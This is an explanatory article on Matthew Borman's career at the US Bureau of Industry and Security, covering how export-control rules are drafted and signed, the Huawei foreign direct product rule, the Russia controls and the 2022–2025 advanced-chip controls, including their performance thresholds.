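# Matthew Borman and the Deputy Assistant Secretaries for Export Administration at the US Bureau of Industry and Security

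## What does the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration do, and who has held the post?

The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration was the senior career official on the rule-writing and licensing side of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Matthew S. Borman, a lawyer who joined the department in 1992, became Deputy Assistant Secretary (DAS) in 2001. He held the post until BIS enlarged and retitled it around the start of 2024, then held the enlarged post until his removal in March 2025. BIS does much of its work by publishing rules, and each one ends with an official's name and title. How much a reader can learn from that name depends on how the agency makes a rule and who has the power to sign it.

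### What BIS controls, and under what law

Most of the items are "dual-use", meaning they have ordinary civilian buyers but are also used in weapons or other military equipment. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List. The Congressional Research Service (2009) described the list as detailed specifications of the equipment, materials, software and technology likely to need an export licence. Each entry has a code and usually a technical threshold. For example, entry 1C216 in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Editorial Clarifications and Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2000) covers a type of high-strength steel only if it can reach a tensile strength of 2,050 megapascals. (BIS was called the Bureau of Export Administration until April 2002.) Whether a particular shipment needs a licence then depends on the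 destination, the buyer and the use.

The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions to which specified exports need a BIS licence. Foreign direct product rules extend US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

The legal basis for US export controls was shaky from 1994 to 2018. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which let the President control exports for reasons of national security, foreign policy or short supply at home, expired on 20 August 1994. President Clinton kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for national emergencies, and he and his successors renewed the emergency each year. Apart from a short revival of the old Act that ended in August 2001, the system ran on emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act is permanent, and BIS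 now issues most of its rules under it.

### The chain of command

An Under Secretary heads BIS and oversees two Assistant Secretaries, one for Export Administration, which writes the rules and handles licences, and one for Export Enforcement, which has the investigators. The President appoints all three with the Senate's consent, according to the Department of Commerce's *DOO 10-16* (2022), the order that defines the Under Secretary's powers. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration ranks directly below the Assistant Secretary and does not need Senate confirmation. Presidents fill many posts of that rank across the government with political appointees, but Borman was a civil servant. *Matthew S. Borman*, his biography at Akin, the law firm he later joined, lists a Presidential Rank Award, which is reserved for career officials.

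A companion order, the Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security* (2017), describes these officials' duties. The Under Secretary "determines the policy". The Assistant Secretary advises on policy, directs the offices of Export Administration and is responsible for issuing its regulations. The order describes the DAS's role in a single sentence, which says that the DAS serves as principal deputy, performs any duties the Assistant Secretary assigns, and does the Assistant Secretary's job when the Assistant Secretary is away.

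On paper, the deputy ran no office of his own. Five offices reported to the Assistant Secretary, as did the Operating Committee, which settles disputes over licences; the Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) set out the same arrangement in its regulations. The deputy's power in practice therefore depended on what each Assistant Secretary delegated and how often that post was filled. The Assistant Secretary's post seems to have been vacant in December 2020. A management list that the Bureau of Industry and Security published that month has no entry for an Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, and the only Export Administration official on it is Borman, under his ordinary title.

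### From draft to publication

Work on a rule starts with staff. The 2017 order makes the Office of Exporter Services responsible for "developing, drafting, and publishing" changes to the EAR, and Export Administration's specialist drafters work in the Regulatory Policy Division. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Leadership and Offices*, Steven Emme, who later became the agency's chief strategy officer, began his BIS career in that division, drafting regulations and handling advisory opinions. A published rule usually names a staff contact, which is a clue to where the draft came from. Larry Christensen, the division's acting director, was the contact for the general rewrite of the EAR that the Bureau of Export Administration (1995) proposed.

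The draft then goes to other departments. The 2018 Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy when maintaining the control list and the list of restricted foreign parties, so those departments see a rule before it is final and can press for changes. Additions to the Entity List go through a separate interagency End-User Review Committee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) lists the committee's chair as the contact and attributes the finding against the listed companies to "the U.S. Government" as a whole.

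Rules classed as "significant" then go to the White House for review. Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the President's budget office reviews such rules from across the government. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on the export of non-defence goods, so it still applies to BIS. The editorial rule of March 2000, whose changes included correcting "Antiqua" to "Antigua", was classed as not significant and did not need this review.

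Once the text is final, an official signs it and BIS sends it to the Office of the Federal Register, which files a copy for public inspection and then publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. The 2000 rule was signed on 9 March, filed on 17 March, and published on 20 March, the day it took effect. Because the filed copy is public, companies can read a rule before it appears in print. The advance copy of BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) opens with a notice of its scheduled publication date.

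### Why the public often comments afterwards

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and then allow a delay before the final version takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act imposes these duties but exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, and the 2000 rule relied on that exemption. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act now goes further and exempts most BIS action under the statute from those requirements. A practical argument for this is that a long notice period would give buyers time to stock up on whatever the rule was about to restrict. The drawback is that companies may have to comply with a rule before BIS has heard what is wrong with it.

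BIS can still ask for comments, and has done so both on proposals and on rules it has already issued. The 1995 rewrite was a proposal, with about two months for comments. When an interim version followed, the Bureau of Export Administration let companies follow either the old text or the new one until the end of 1996. The chip controls of October 2022 were an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments on it. BIS released that rule and invited comments on 7 October, then published it in the Federal Register on 13 October.

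### Who may sign, and what a signature proves

The power to issue a BIS rule starts with the Secretary of Commerce. The 2022 order delegates the Secretary's authority under the Export Control Reform Act to the Under Secretary, who may delegate it further, and the 2017 order puts the Assistant Secretary in charge of BIS's export-control functions, "including the issuance of related regulations". Under these orders, the DAS can sign a rule if the Assistant Secretary has assigned that duty to the DAS, or if the DAS is performing the Assistant Secretary's duties during an absence or a vacancy. Neither order gives the DAS, by name, standing authority to sign rules.

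A signature block, the name and title at the end of a rule, therefore shows that this official formally issued the text on the agency's behalf. It is good evidence of who held which post on that date, but weak evidence of who wrote the rule or chose the policy, because lower-level staff did the drafting and the policy was often decided higher up or outside BIS entirely. The 2015 rule, for example, carried out what governments had agreed the year before in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024) gave effect to an Act of Congress that had already widened the controls.

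The technical content of a rule can also come from other people. Thea Rozman Kendler (2024), then Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, told a BIS conference that the agency's licensing officers, many of them engineers, had worked with the intelligence services to map the technologies for which China depended on the United States and its allies. She said this map supplied the "building blocks" of the advanced-chip rule. A deputy may still have played a large role by commissioning a draft, rewriting it or arguing for it with other departments, but showing this would require other evidence, such as testimony, correspondence or the recollections of colleagues.

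### The rest of the job

Export Administration also handled license applications. Kendler put the 2023 total at nearly 40,000, with an average processing time of 32 days when applications for China are excluded. In the same year, Export Administration published 45 rules and added 466 names to the Entity List.

Commerce decides licences together with other departments. Executive Order 12981, signed by Clinton in December 1995, sets time limits for those departments to review an application and a process for resolving disagreements. A contested case goes first to the Operating Committee, then to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which the Assistant Secretary chairs, and then to a cabinet-level board. In 2023 the Operating Committee heard 614 applications, roughly one in 65 of the total, while the advisory committee heard 45 and the board none. The DAS stands in when the Assistant Secretary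 is absent, and so could also chair the advisory committee.

Deputy Assistant Secretaries also dealt with disputes over jurisdiction. The State Department licenses weapons and BIS licenses dual-use items, and a company unsure which regime covers its product can ask for a ruling. Kevin Wolf, then Assistant Secretary, explained in a 2015 speech (*Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf*) that staff at State, Commerce and Defense resolved most of these requests and sent the rest up to the Deputy Assistant Secretaries.

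The official biographies add a group of duties with little connection to exports:

- **Defence industrial base.** BIS surveys the companies that supply the US military, to find out whether they could meet its needs.
- **Section 232.** Under this section of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the department investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, and the President can respond with tariffs.
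- **Chemical Weapons Convention.** BIS administers the treaty's requirements for American industry.
- **Additional Protocol.** BIS does the same for a US agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that gives its inspectors more information and access.

Section 232 created a lot of work after the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018, because American companies could apply to have particular products excluded. *Matthew S. Borman*, a biography published by CSIS, the Washington think tank where he became a non-resident expert, credits him with leading the two investigations and the exclusion process, and with issuing decisions on about 500,000 requests. That is more than twelve times the number of export licence applications BIS handled in 2023. With so many requests, he must have supervised the decisions rather than made each one himself.

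The job's export responsibilities also grew. An early BIS biography of Borman refers only to controls on dual-use items, while Stanford Law School's *Matthew S. Borman*, written in 2023 for a conference there, refers to "dual-use and military items". Between the two, the Obama administration moved control of many less sensitive military parts from the State Department to Commerce.

### Holders before 2001

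Signature blocks from the 1990s are little help in identifying Borman's predecessors, because the political appointee signed even minor rules. Sue E. Eckert, as Assistant Secretary, signed a rule issued in May 1997 with more than 90 numbered amendments, many of them corrections of wording (Bureau of Export Administration, 1997). Her successor, R. Roger Majak, signed the March 2000 rule with the corrected spelling of Antigua, and neither document mentions a deputy.

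Iain S. Baird may have been DAS for part of that decade. In 1994, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, thanked an "Iain Baird" of the Department of Commerce among the outside reviewers of a report. The acknowledgement does not give his job title, so it does not confirm that he was DAS. Borman is the earliest confirmed holder of the post.

### Borman's route to the post

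Borman studied history at Northwestern and Northeastern universities and earned his law degree from New York University in 1988. After a few years in private practice, he joined the Commerce Department in 1992, in the Office of Chief Counsel for Export Administration, whose lawyers advise the export-control agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Matthew S. Borman*, his last official biography, lists his work there on attempts to revise the Export Administration Act, investigations by Congress and government auditors, Freedom of Information Act requests, and cooperation with foreign governments, which included helping former Soviet republics and Warsaw Pact countries write export-control laws. He later became acting chief of the Enforcement and Litigation Division, which advised the agency's enforcement side on its cases.

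When he became deputy, Borman was a lawyer who already knew the statute's defects and had worked on failed efforts to replace it. He was still in the post when Congress replaced it in 2018, and the CSIS biography lists drafting the Export Control Reform Act among the projects in which he "played a central role".

His exact start date is uncertain. An archived biography from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2001), dated 26 February 2001, describes him as the current DAS. But it uses a name the agency did not have until April 2002, so someone must have revised the text after that. The February date may be when he was appointed or when the page was first written. The later biographies all give the same year.

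Akin dates Borman's time as DAS from 2001 to 2023, while BIS dates it from 2001 to 2024. News reports from the time slightly favour BIS. In late January 2024, Eileen Albanese, an office director at BIS, said the agency was still hiring for the post Borman took next, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reorganizing Offices, Hiring New Senior Officials* (2024). Kendler had announced his appointment by 28 March. Akin's "2023" probably refers to his last full year under the old title.

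These biographies also differ in how much they claim for him. The BIS page describes him as "responsible for implementing" export controls, which matches the formal position of a deputy. Akin's describes him as leading "virtually every significant U.S. export control policy program" of the past 20 years. A law firm has an obvious reason to praise a new recruit, so that description is weak evidence unless other sources support it.

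### The 2024 reorganisation

By early 2024 the old structure was under strain because new controls on China and Russia had added to the workload and Congress was pressing BIS to do more about critical technologies. Albanese described the reorganization plan as separating licensing from evaluating and protecting emerging technologies. Kendler told the March conference that an internal review had found two main areas of work in Export Administration, and that BIS, with congressional approval, had created a Deputy Assistant Secretary for each.

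The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade took over licensing, outreach and training, along with three of the five existing offices, including Exporter Services and its rule-drafters. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Technology Security took over the other two offices, which handle the defence industrial base, section 232 work, and analysis of technology and trade data. This branch also took on a task under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and to put suitable controls on them.

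BIS placed a Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary above both deputies, and Kendler announced that it had "elevated national treasure Matt Borman" to the position. Borman also oversaw a new International Policy Office, which deals with allied governments and develops controls country by country. He now had two deputies and an office formally beneath him, whereas the 2017 order had given the DAS none. The change also put another official between him and the staff who drafted the rules.

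BIS appointed Eric Longnecker, a longtime official at the agency, as the first deputy for Technology Security earlier in 2024. Julia Khersonsky, previously a foreign affairs officer at the State Department, became the first deputy for Strategic Trade in July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Names Officials Heading Reorganized Export Administration Division* (2024).

Sources use two versions of Borman's new title. A 2024 Bureau of Industry and Security management list and the agency's leadership page from before the two deputies' names were added use "Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration". His last BIS biography and those from Akin and CSIS use "Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade and Technology Security". BIS describes the duties in identical words under both titles, so they refer to the same job.

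## Which export rules did Borman sign or shape before October 2022?

Borman signed at least three major rules before the chip controls of October 2022, all of them in 2020. Two rules in April tightened controls on sales to China and other countries of security concern, and one in August extended the restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. More senior officials had signed the earlier rules. An Assistant Secretary signed the China rule of 2007, and the Commerce Secretary signed the first version of the Huawei rule. On Russia, the best evidence of Borman's influence concerns his negotiations with allied governments.

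### The China military end-use rule of 2007

In the mid-2000s, companies could export many products on the Commerce Control List to China without a licence, even for most military uses. On 6 July 2006 BIS proposed requiring a licence for products in 47 entries on the list if the company knew that they were for a military end use in China, such as building a weapon.

The final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), responds to 57 public comments totaling more than 1,000 pages. Exporters argued that Chinese buyers could get many of the products elsewhere, often from Chinese manufacturers. They also pointed out that a company selling through distributors may not know who will use its goods. BIS reviewed each entry again, considering the product's availability from other suppliers, the volume of American sales and,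 above all, its military value. The review left 31 full or partial entries covering about 20 kinds of product, including aircraft engines, lasers and inertial navigation systems.

BIS had also proposed to judge licence applications for products it already controlled on national security grounds by whether the export would make a "material contribution" to China's military capabilities. Exporters commented that this was too broad, so BIS kept the narrower wording in force since 1983, "direct and significant", but it used "material contribution" for the new military end-use control.

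Commenters warned that the United States would be acting alone because some European members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did not plan to adopt a similar control. BIS agreed that some members had no such plans but said others would consider one.

The rule also made some trade easier. A Chinese company with a record of purely civilian work could apply to become a "validated end-user" and receive specified products without individual licences if it let US officials inspect its sites. For most other licensed exports worth more than $50,000, the American seller had to get a statement about the end user from China's Ministry of Commerce.

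Christopher A. Padilla, then Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, signed the rule. BIS published it on 19 June 2007, and Borman presented it to exporters the next day. In his slides, *Final Revisions to Export Controls for the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2007), Borman estimated that the validated end-user scheme could free about $100 million of exports a year from individual licensing. He attributed the cut from 47 entries to 31 largely to the public comments.

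The rule gave the Deputy Assistant Secretary one task, which was to tell applicants whether they had been validated. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would make that decision by unanimous vote. Borman's documented role in the 2007 rule was therefore to explain it and help run it. He may also have helped write it, but neither the rule nor the slides give evidence of that.

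### The April 2020 rules

BIS extended the military end-use control to Russia in September 2014 and to Venezuela that November. On 28 April 2020 it published a much broader version, *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020). The 2007 rule for China had restricted listed products based only on their intended use. Under the new rule, a listed product also needed a licence if it was going to the Chinese armed forces, the national police or an intelligence agency, whatever they meant to do with it.

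The rule also widened the definition of military end use. Previously, an item counted as being for the "use" of military equipment only if it was for all six activities in the definition, from operation to refurbishing. Now any one of them, such as repair, was enough. BIS added more than a dozen entries to the product list and replaced case-by-case review of applications with a presumption that it would refuse them.

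Even before this, companies submitted only two or three applications a year for the affected military uses and users, according to BIS, which thought the likelihood of refusal explained the low number. The control mostly worked by deterring companies from attempting sales.

Some of the changes reversed what exporters had won in 2007. Two of the added entries, 5A992 and 5D992, which cover lower-level encryption products, were ones BIS had taken off the earlier list after companies objected. Companies had no formal chance to object to the April rule in advance, because BIS used its exemption from public notice and comment. Later in 2020, BIS also adopted a version of the "material contribution" test for products controlled on national security grounds, according to its *Published 2020*.

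Under the wider control, exporters had to work out for themselves which Chinese companies counted as military. In December 2020, partly in response to requests from the public, BIS published a first list of 103 military end users, 58 of them under China and 45 under Russia. A company's absence from the list did not mean it was safe to supply.

The second April rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020), removed a licence exception that had allowed sales of some national security items to civilian buyers in countries of security concern without prior review by BIS. A licence exception lets a company make an export that would otherwise need a licence, if it meets certain conditions.

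BIS argued that these countries were merging civilian and military technology development, which made it hard for exporters to know where a product would end up. It cited export data on the exception's current users, the countries' published strategies, and enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had passed goods to the military, but gave no figures for any of them. It acknowledged that many governments bring civilian and defence research together for ordinary economic reasons.

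Borman signed both rules as Deputy Assistant Secretary while Richard Ashooh was still Assistant Secretary, so he did not need a vacancy to sign. Ashooh must have delegated the task or been away. The text of both rules describes them as carrying out the White House's National Security Strategy of December 2017, and lists Eileen Albanese, the office director who later described the 2024 reorganisation, as the contact. The broad policy therefore came from Borman's superiors, and his subordinates probably did at least some of the detailed work.

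### The vacancy of 2020–2021

Ashooh left on 16 July 2020, and the post had no Senate-confirmed holder until Thea Kendler arrived around the end of 2021. A page on the U.S. Department of Commerce's website, *Matthew Borman, Acting Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, BIS*, confirms that Borman held the acting title at some point, but gives no dates. He was still signing as Deputy Assistant Secretary a month after Ashooh left, and BIS's management list for December 2020 also gives him that title. He therefore probably became Acting Assistant Secretary in 2021, though he may have been standing in as deputy since Ashooh left.

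During the vacancy Borman was the most senior official in Export Administration, and BIS issued three of its best-known China measures in this period.

### How the Huawei rule works

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, and added 46 more that August. It cited a US indictment that charged Huawei with criminal violations and accused the company of deceiving American investigators. Suppliers needed a licence to send the listed companies anything subject to US export controls.

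This left a large gap, because those controls usually covered foreign-made goods only if they contained enough controlled American parts or fell under the existing, narrower foreign direct product rule. Huawei could design a chip using American software and hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce it outside the United States on American machines. The finished chip could still fall outside US control.

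BIS first tried to close the gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 15 May 2020 and appeared in the Federal Register (2020) on 19 May. The rule added a footnote to Huawei's entries on the Entity List. The footnote covered designs that Huawei created with specified American technology or software, and chips that a foreign factory made from Huawei's designs using equipment derived from such technology. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross signed the rule.

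BIS received eleven comments. A few warned that Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, and that this put suppliers already subject to US controls at a disadvantage to foreign competitors who were not. BIS responded in August with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which dropped the requirement that the design be Huawei's. After that change, a foreign supplier had to work through these steps:

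1. **Check the technology behind the product.** The rule covers a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of US-controlled technology or software in any of 16 control-list entries for electronics, computing and telecommunications.
2. **Check the factory.** The rule also covers a product if the plant that made it, or any equipment essential to making it, is itself the direct product of US-origin technology or software in those entries. Testing machines count as essential equipment, and an unfinished wafer counts as a product.
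3. **Look for a link to Huawei.** If the product meets either of the first two tests, the supplier must ask whether it knows, or has reason to know, that the product will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or will help to develop or produce it. A link also exists if Huawei is a party to the deal, for example as buyer or end user.
4. **Apply for a licence.** BIS presumes that it will refuse, but it considers applications case by case if the product can support only telecoms technology below the 5G level.

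Suppose a Taiwanese company designs a phone chip, and a Taiwanese foundry makes it and tests it with a machine built from the listed American technology. Under the May rule, the company could sell that chip to Huawei without a licence, because Huawei had not designed it. After August, the company needed a licence.

The same approach could work against other buyers, and BIS reused it in the chip controls of October 2022. The factory test gives the rule its reach, because a single essential machine can bring a plant's output within it. Companies complained that they could not trace supply chains that far. An industry association asked BIS to exclude older technology, such as analogue chips made with 28-nanometre and older processes. BIS refused because the government had considered a technical cut-off before the May rule and decided that it needed to review every transaction.

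The August rule also added 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 destinations to the Entity List, many of them cloud-computing businesses. It ended a temporary licence that had let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones running. Rural US carriers had relied on the licence, and one trade group estimated that as many as a quarter of them used Huawei equipment. BIS kept only a narrow exemption for sharing information about security flaws.

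Borman, a career official, signed the August rule as Deputy Assistant Secretary, while the Secretary had signed the May version. The August rule moved the policy further in the same direction. Both versions name the same policy analyst, Sharron Cook of the Regulatory Policy Division, as the contact for questions about the foreign direct product rule, so some of the same staff probably worked on both. The Secretary's signature in May suggests that someone well above Borman's level made, or at least approved, the decision to build the mechanism.

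### SMIC and the supercomputing centres

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest chip foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added it and 76 other organisations, including the drone maker DJI, to the list, effective 18 December 2020. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Publishes Additions to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020), a law firm's summary, gives the official reason as China's military-civil fusion policy and "evidence of activities between SMIC and entities of concern" in China's military industry.

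*Commerce Department Adds 77 Companies and Individuals to the Entity List* (2020), by the law firm Covington, explains that suppliers to the 77 faced the same licence requirement as Huawei's suppliers had in 2019, and that BIS would presume denial for most applications. This threatened a foundry's supply of American manufacturing equipment.

Under a new President, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, effective 8 April 2021. Four were national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three were the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, Sunway Microelectronics and Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, which design processors.

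Borman probably signed both listings, since he was the senior official in Export Administration and had signed the Huawei rule in August. This is an inference from the vacancy, however, and a Secretary can sign in place of the usual official, as happened with the Huawei rule of May 2020.

A signature would in any case be weak evidence of who chose SMIC or the supercomputing centres, because the End-User Review Committee makes these decisions. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members come from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Under the voting procedure set out in the August 2020 rule, the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Commerce could therefore be outvoted on a new listing and still have to publish it.

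### The controls on Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted sales to Russia of semiconductors, circuit boards, software, aircraft components and other goods that its military and industry needed. Kendler had filled the vacant post of Assistant Secretary by then, so Borman was no longer the likely signatory. The evidence for his role in these restrictions is his own account and colleagues' praise.

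In a 2024 Federal News Network interview, *This fed is helping stop weapons from going towards Russia's war efforts*, Borman said that he and a senior BIS engineer flew to Brussels about a week before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Washington already thought was imminent, to discuss controls with the European Commission and key member states. They planned to stay about two days but stayed a week because there was so much technical detail to settle. The Commission's trade department was BIS's direct counterpart, but it needed the agreement of all 27 member states, each of which had some export-control powers of its own. Borman therefore had to negotiate with both the Commission and the member states, particularly Germany, France and the Netherlands.

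He also said BIS needed the allies because the United States has no monopoly on high technology, so controls it imposes alone have limited effect. The foreign direct product rule helps because, in Borman's words, "basically every integrated circuit" of significance depends on American software, technology or tools. BIS had been expanding its use of the rule to keep such chips from Russia.

Borman acknowledged that exports of the restricted goods to countries outside the coalition rose sharply at first, and that those countries then resold the goods to Russia. He said BIS assessed that Russia was paying more and waiting longer for its components, but he gave no figures.

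Mark Gitenstein, then US ambassador to the European Union, credited Borman with quickly assembling a coalition of 36 countries "from scratch". His praise appears in Borman's profile as a finalist for the Service to America Medals, an award for federal employees. Gitenstein was well placed to see the Brussels talks, so his statement gives Borman's account some support. Borman put the coalition at 39 countries, including the United States. It may have grown, or the two men may have counted differently.

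Other tributes in the profile are much broader. Alan Estevez, who became Under Secretary in 2022, gave Borman the same credit for two decades of policy as Akin's biography does. The wording is almost identical, so the biography's version probably comes from Estevez and should not count as a second source. Estevez ran BIS for only the last part of that period, and people quoted in an award profile have reason to be generous.

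He said of working with Borman, "You set the strategy and then Matt is the very next person" to consult on how to carry it out. Borman likewise described his position as a career post that reported directly to political appointees. By both accounts, the appointees set the aim, and Borman's influence came from working out which items to restrict, how to write the controls and what the allies would accept.

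## What part did Borman play in the advanced-chip controls of 2022 to 2025?

Borman signed two later additions to the US controls on advanced chips as Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) dealt with chipmaking equipment and memory, and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) dealt with foundries. Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, signed the rule that began the controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), and its main revision, issued a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

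In December 2022, under his old title, Borman also signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), which restricted sales to the memory-chip maker YMTC and the AI-chip designer Cambricon. A month later Kendler signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the first chip rule to Macau. She also signed the equipment rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published alongside the chip revision. In February 2025 Borman signed a correction to the foundry rule, which the bureau published under the same title as the original.

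| Published | Rule | Main effect | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 | First chip controls | Created control-list entry 3A090 and required licences for advanced chips and some chipmaking equipment going to China | Kendler |
| 19 December 2022 | Entity List additions | Added 36 organisations, including YMTC and Cambricon companies | Borman |
| 18 January 2023 | Macau update | Applied the first rule's China controls to Macau | Kendler |
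| 25 October 2023 | Advanced computing rule | Replaced the chip test and covered more countries | Kendler |
| 25 October 2023 | Chipmaking equipment rule | Covered more types of equipment and more countries | Kendler |
| 4 April 2024 | Corrections | Corrected and clarified the October 2023 rules | Not confirmed |
| 5 December 2024 | Equipment and memory rule | Added foreign direct product rules and a control on high-bandwidth memory | Borman |
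| 5 December 2024 | Companion Entity List rule | Named companies subject to the new equipment controls | Not confirmed |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions | Not confirmed |
| 16 January 2025 | Foundry rule | Made foundries presume that advanced chips need a licence | Borman |
| 14 February 2025 | Correction to the foundry rule | Fixed the licence table for 3A090 | Borman |

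Kendler was still Assistant Secretary when Borman signed the rules of December 2024 and January 2025, and no reason for the change of signatory appears in the signature blocks. Borman's promotion does not explain it, because he had already signed the December 2022 rule as an ordinary deputy. The rules' formal importance does not explain it either, because BIS classed both the December 2022 listings and the Macau update as not significant, but Borman signed the listings and Kendler signed the update.

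### The 2022 test and the chip that escaped it

The first rule put advanced chips in a new control-list entry, 3A090, and computers containing them in another, 4A090. Companies needed a licence to send either to China, and BIS would presume refusal in most cases. Foreign manufacturers made many of these chips, so BIS added two foreign direct product rules, building on the approach it had used against Huawei. It also widened an existing one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Americans also needed a licence to help produce the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

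A chip fell under 3A090 if it passed two thresholds:

- **Data transfer:** it could exchange data with other chips (apart from ordinary working memory) at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- **Processing:** it scored 4,800 or more. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on.

The transfer rate mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre chip, could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score was therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

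Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score, 4,992, but a transfer rate of only 400 gigabytes per second. Because a chip had to meet both thresholds, the A800 fell outside 3A090. BIS later said it had learned that some chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

### How the 2023 revision closed the gap

The October 2023 rule dropped the transfer-rate threshold, so the A800's score was now enough to bring it under control. The new measure, "total processing performance", works much like the old score. It is defined as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up across all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a unit can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers usually count each such calculation as two operations. A chip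 reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, as the Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated in the February 2025 text of the entry.

A single threshold would have left another way out, since a company could replace one powerful chip with several smaller ones. BIS therefore added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. A chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if it has either:

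- a total processing performance of at least 4,800; or
- a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

A data-centre chip with a performance of 1,800 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it needs a licence even though its performance is far below 4,800. A second category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips, and a new licence exception allowed some sales of these chips after notice to BIS. Chips with a performance below 4,800, including many gaming products, are exempt if their makers did not design or market them for data centres.

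The revision also extended the licence requirements to more countries. They now covered countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and others that raised national security or missile concerns, apart from close partners. BIS would generally refuse licences for sales to embargoed countries and approve them for sales elsewhere, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau.

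The companion equipment rule moved the controlled machines into existing control-list entries and added more types. For one category of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, it also removed the minimum share of American content usually needed to bring a foreign-made machine under US control.

Companies had raised several objections to the first rule. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the 3A090 calculation. Others argued that foreign companies would design American components out of their products, which would hurt US suppliers without stopping China. BIS replied that it had narrowed the controls and would consider, when reviewing licences, how easily a buyer could replace the American item. Some wanted more time to prepare, but BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile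 equipment and parts.

### The rule of December 2024: equipment and memory

The first of the two major chip rules that Borman signed aimed to slow China's efforts to build its own advanced chip industry. BIS wrote that China was responding to the earlier controls by supporting chip research, building more facilities to supply its chip factories, and funding domestic makers of chipmaking equipment.

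Its new foreign direct product rules covered specified chipmaking equipment made abroad with US technology, software or tools. They also covered equipment containing a component, such as a chip, that required US technology, software or tools to make. Under this second provision, a single chip could bring a machine built entirely outside the United States under US control. The provision applied broadly because modern machines contain chips and, as Borman had noted, nearly all significant chips depend on American technology.

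These rules applied only to certain destinations and buyers. A companion rule marked 16 companies on the Entity List with a new "footnote 5", which extended the controls to foreign-made equipment destined for them. Six weeks later, the foundry rule applied the same treatment to any factory producing advanced logic or memory chips in the places of concern, without BIS having to list the factory first. The rule applied if the supplier knew where the equipment was going.

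The December rule also created 3A090.c, which controls high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this memory to move large amounts of data quickly. Without a separate control, Chinese companies could import the memory and pair it with their own processors. The entry covers memory that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. It does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing.

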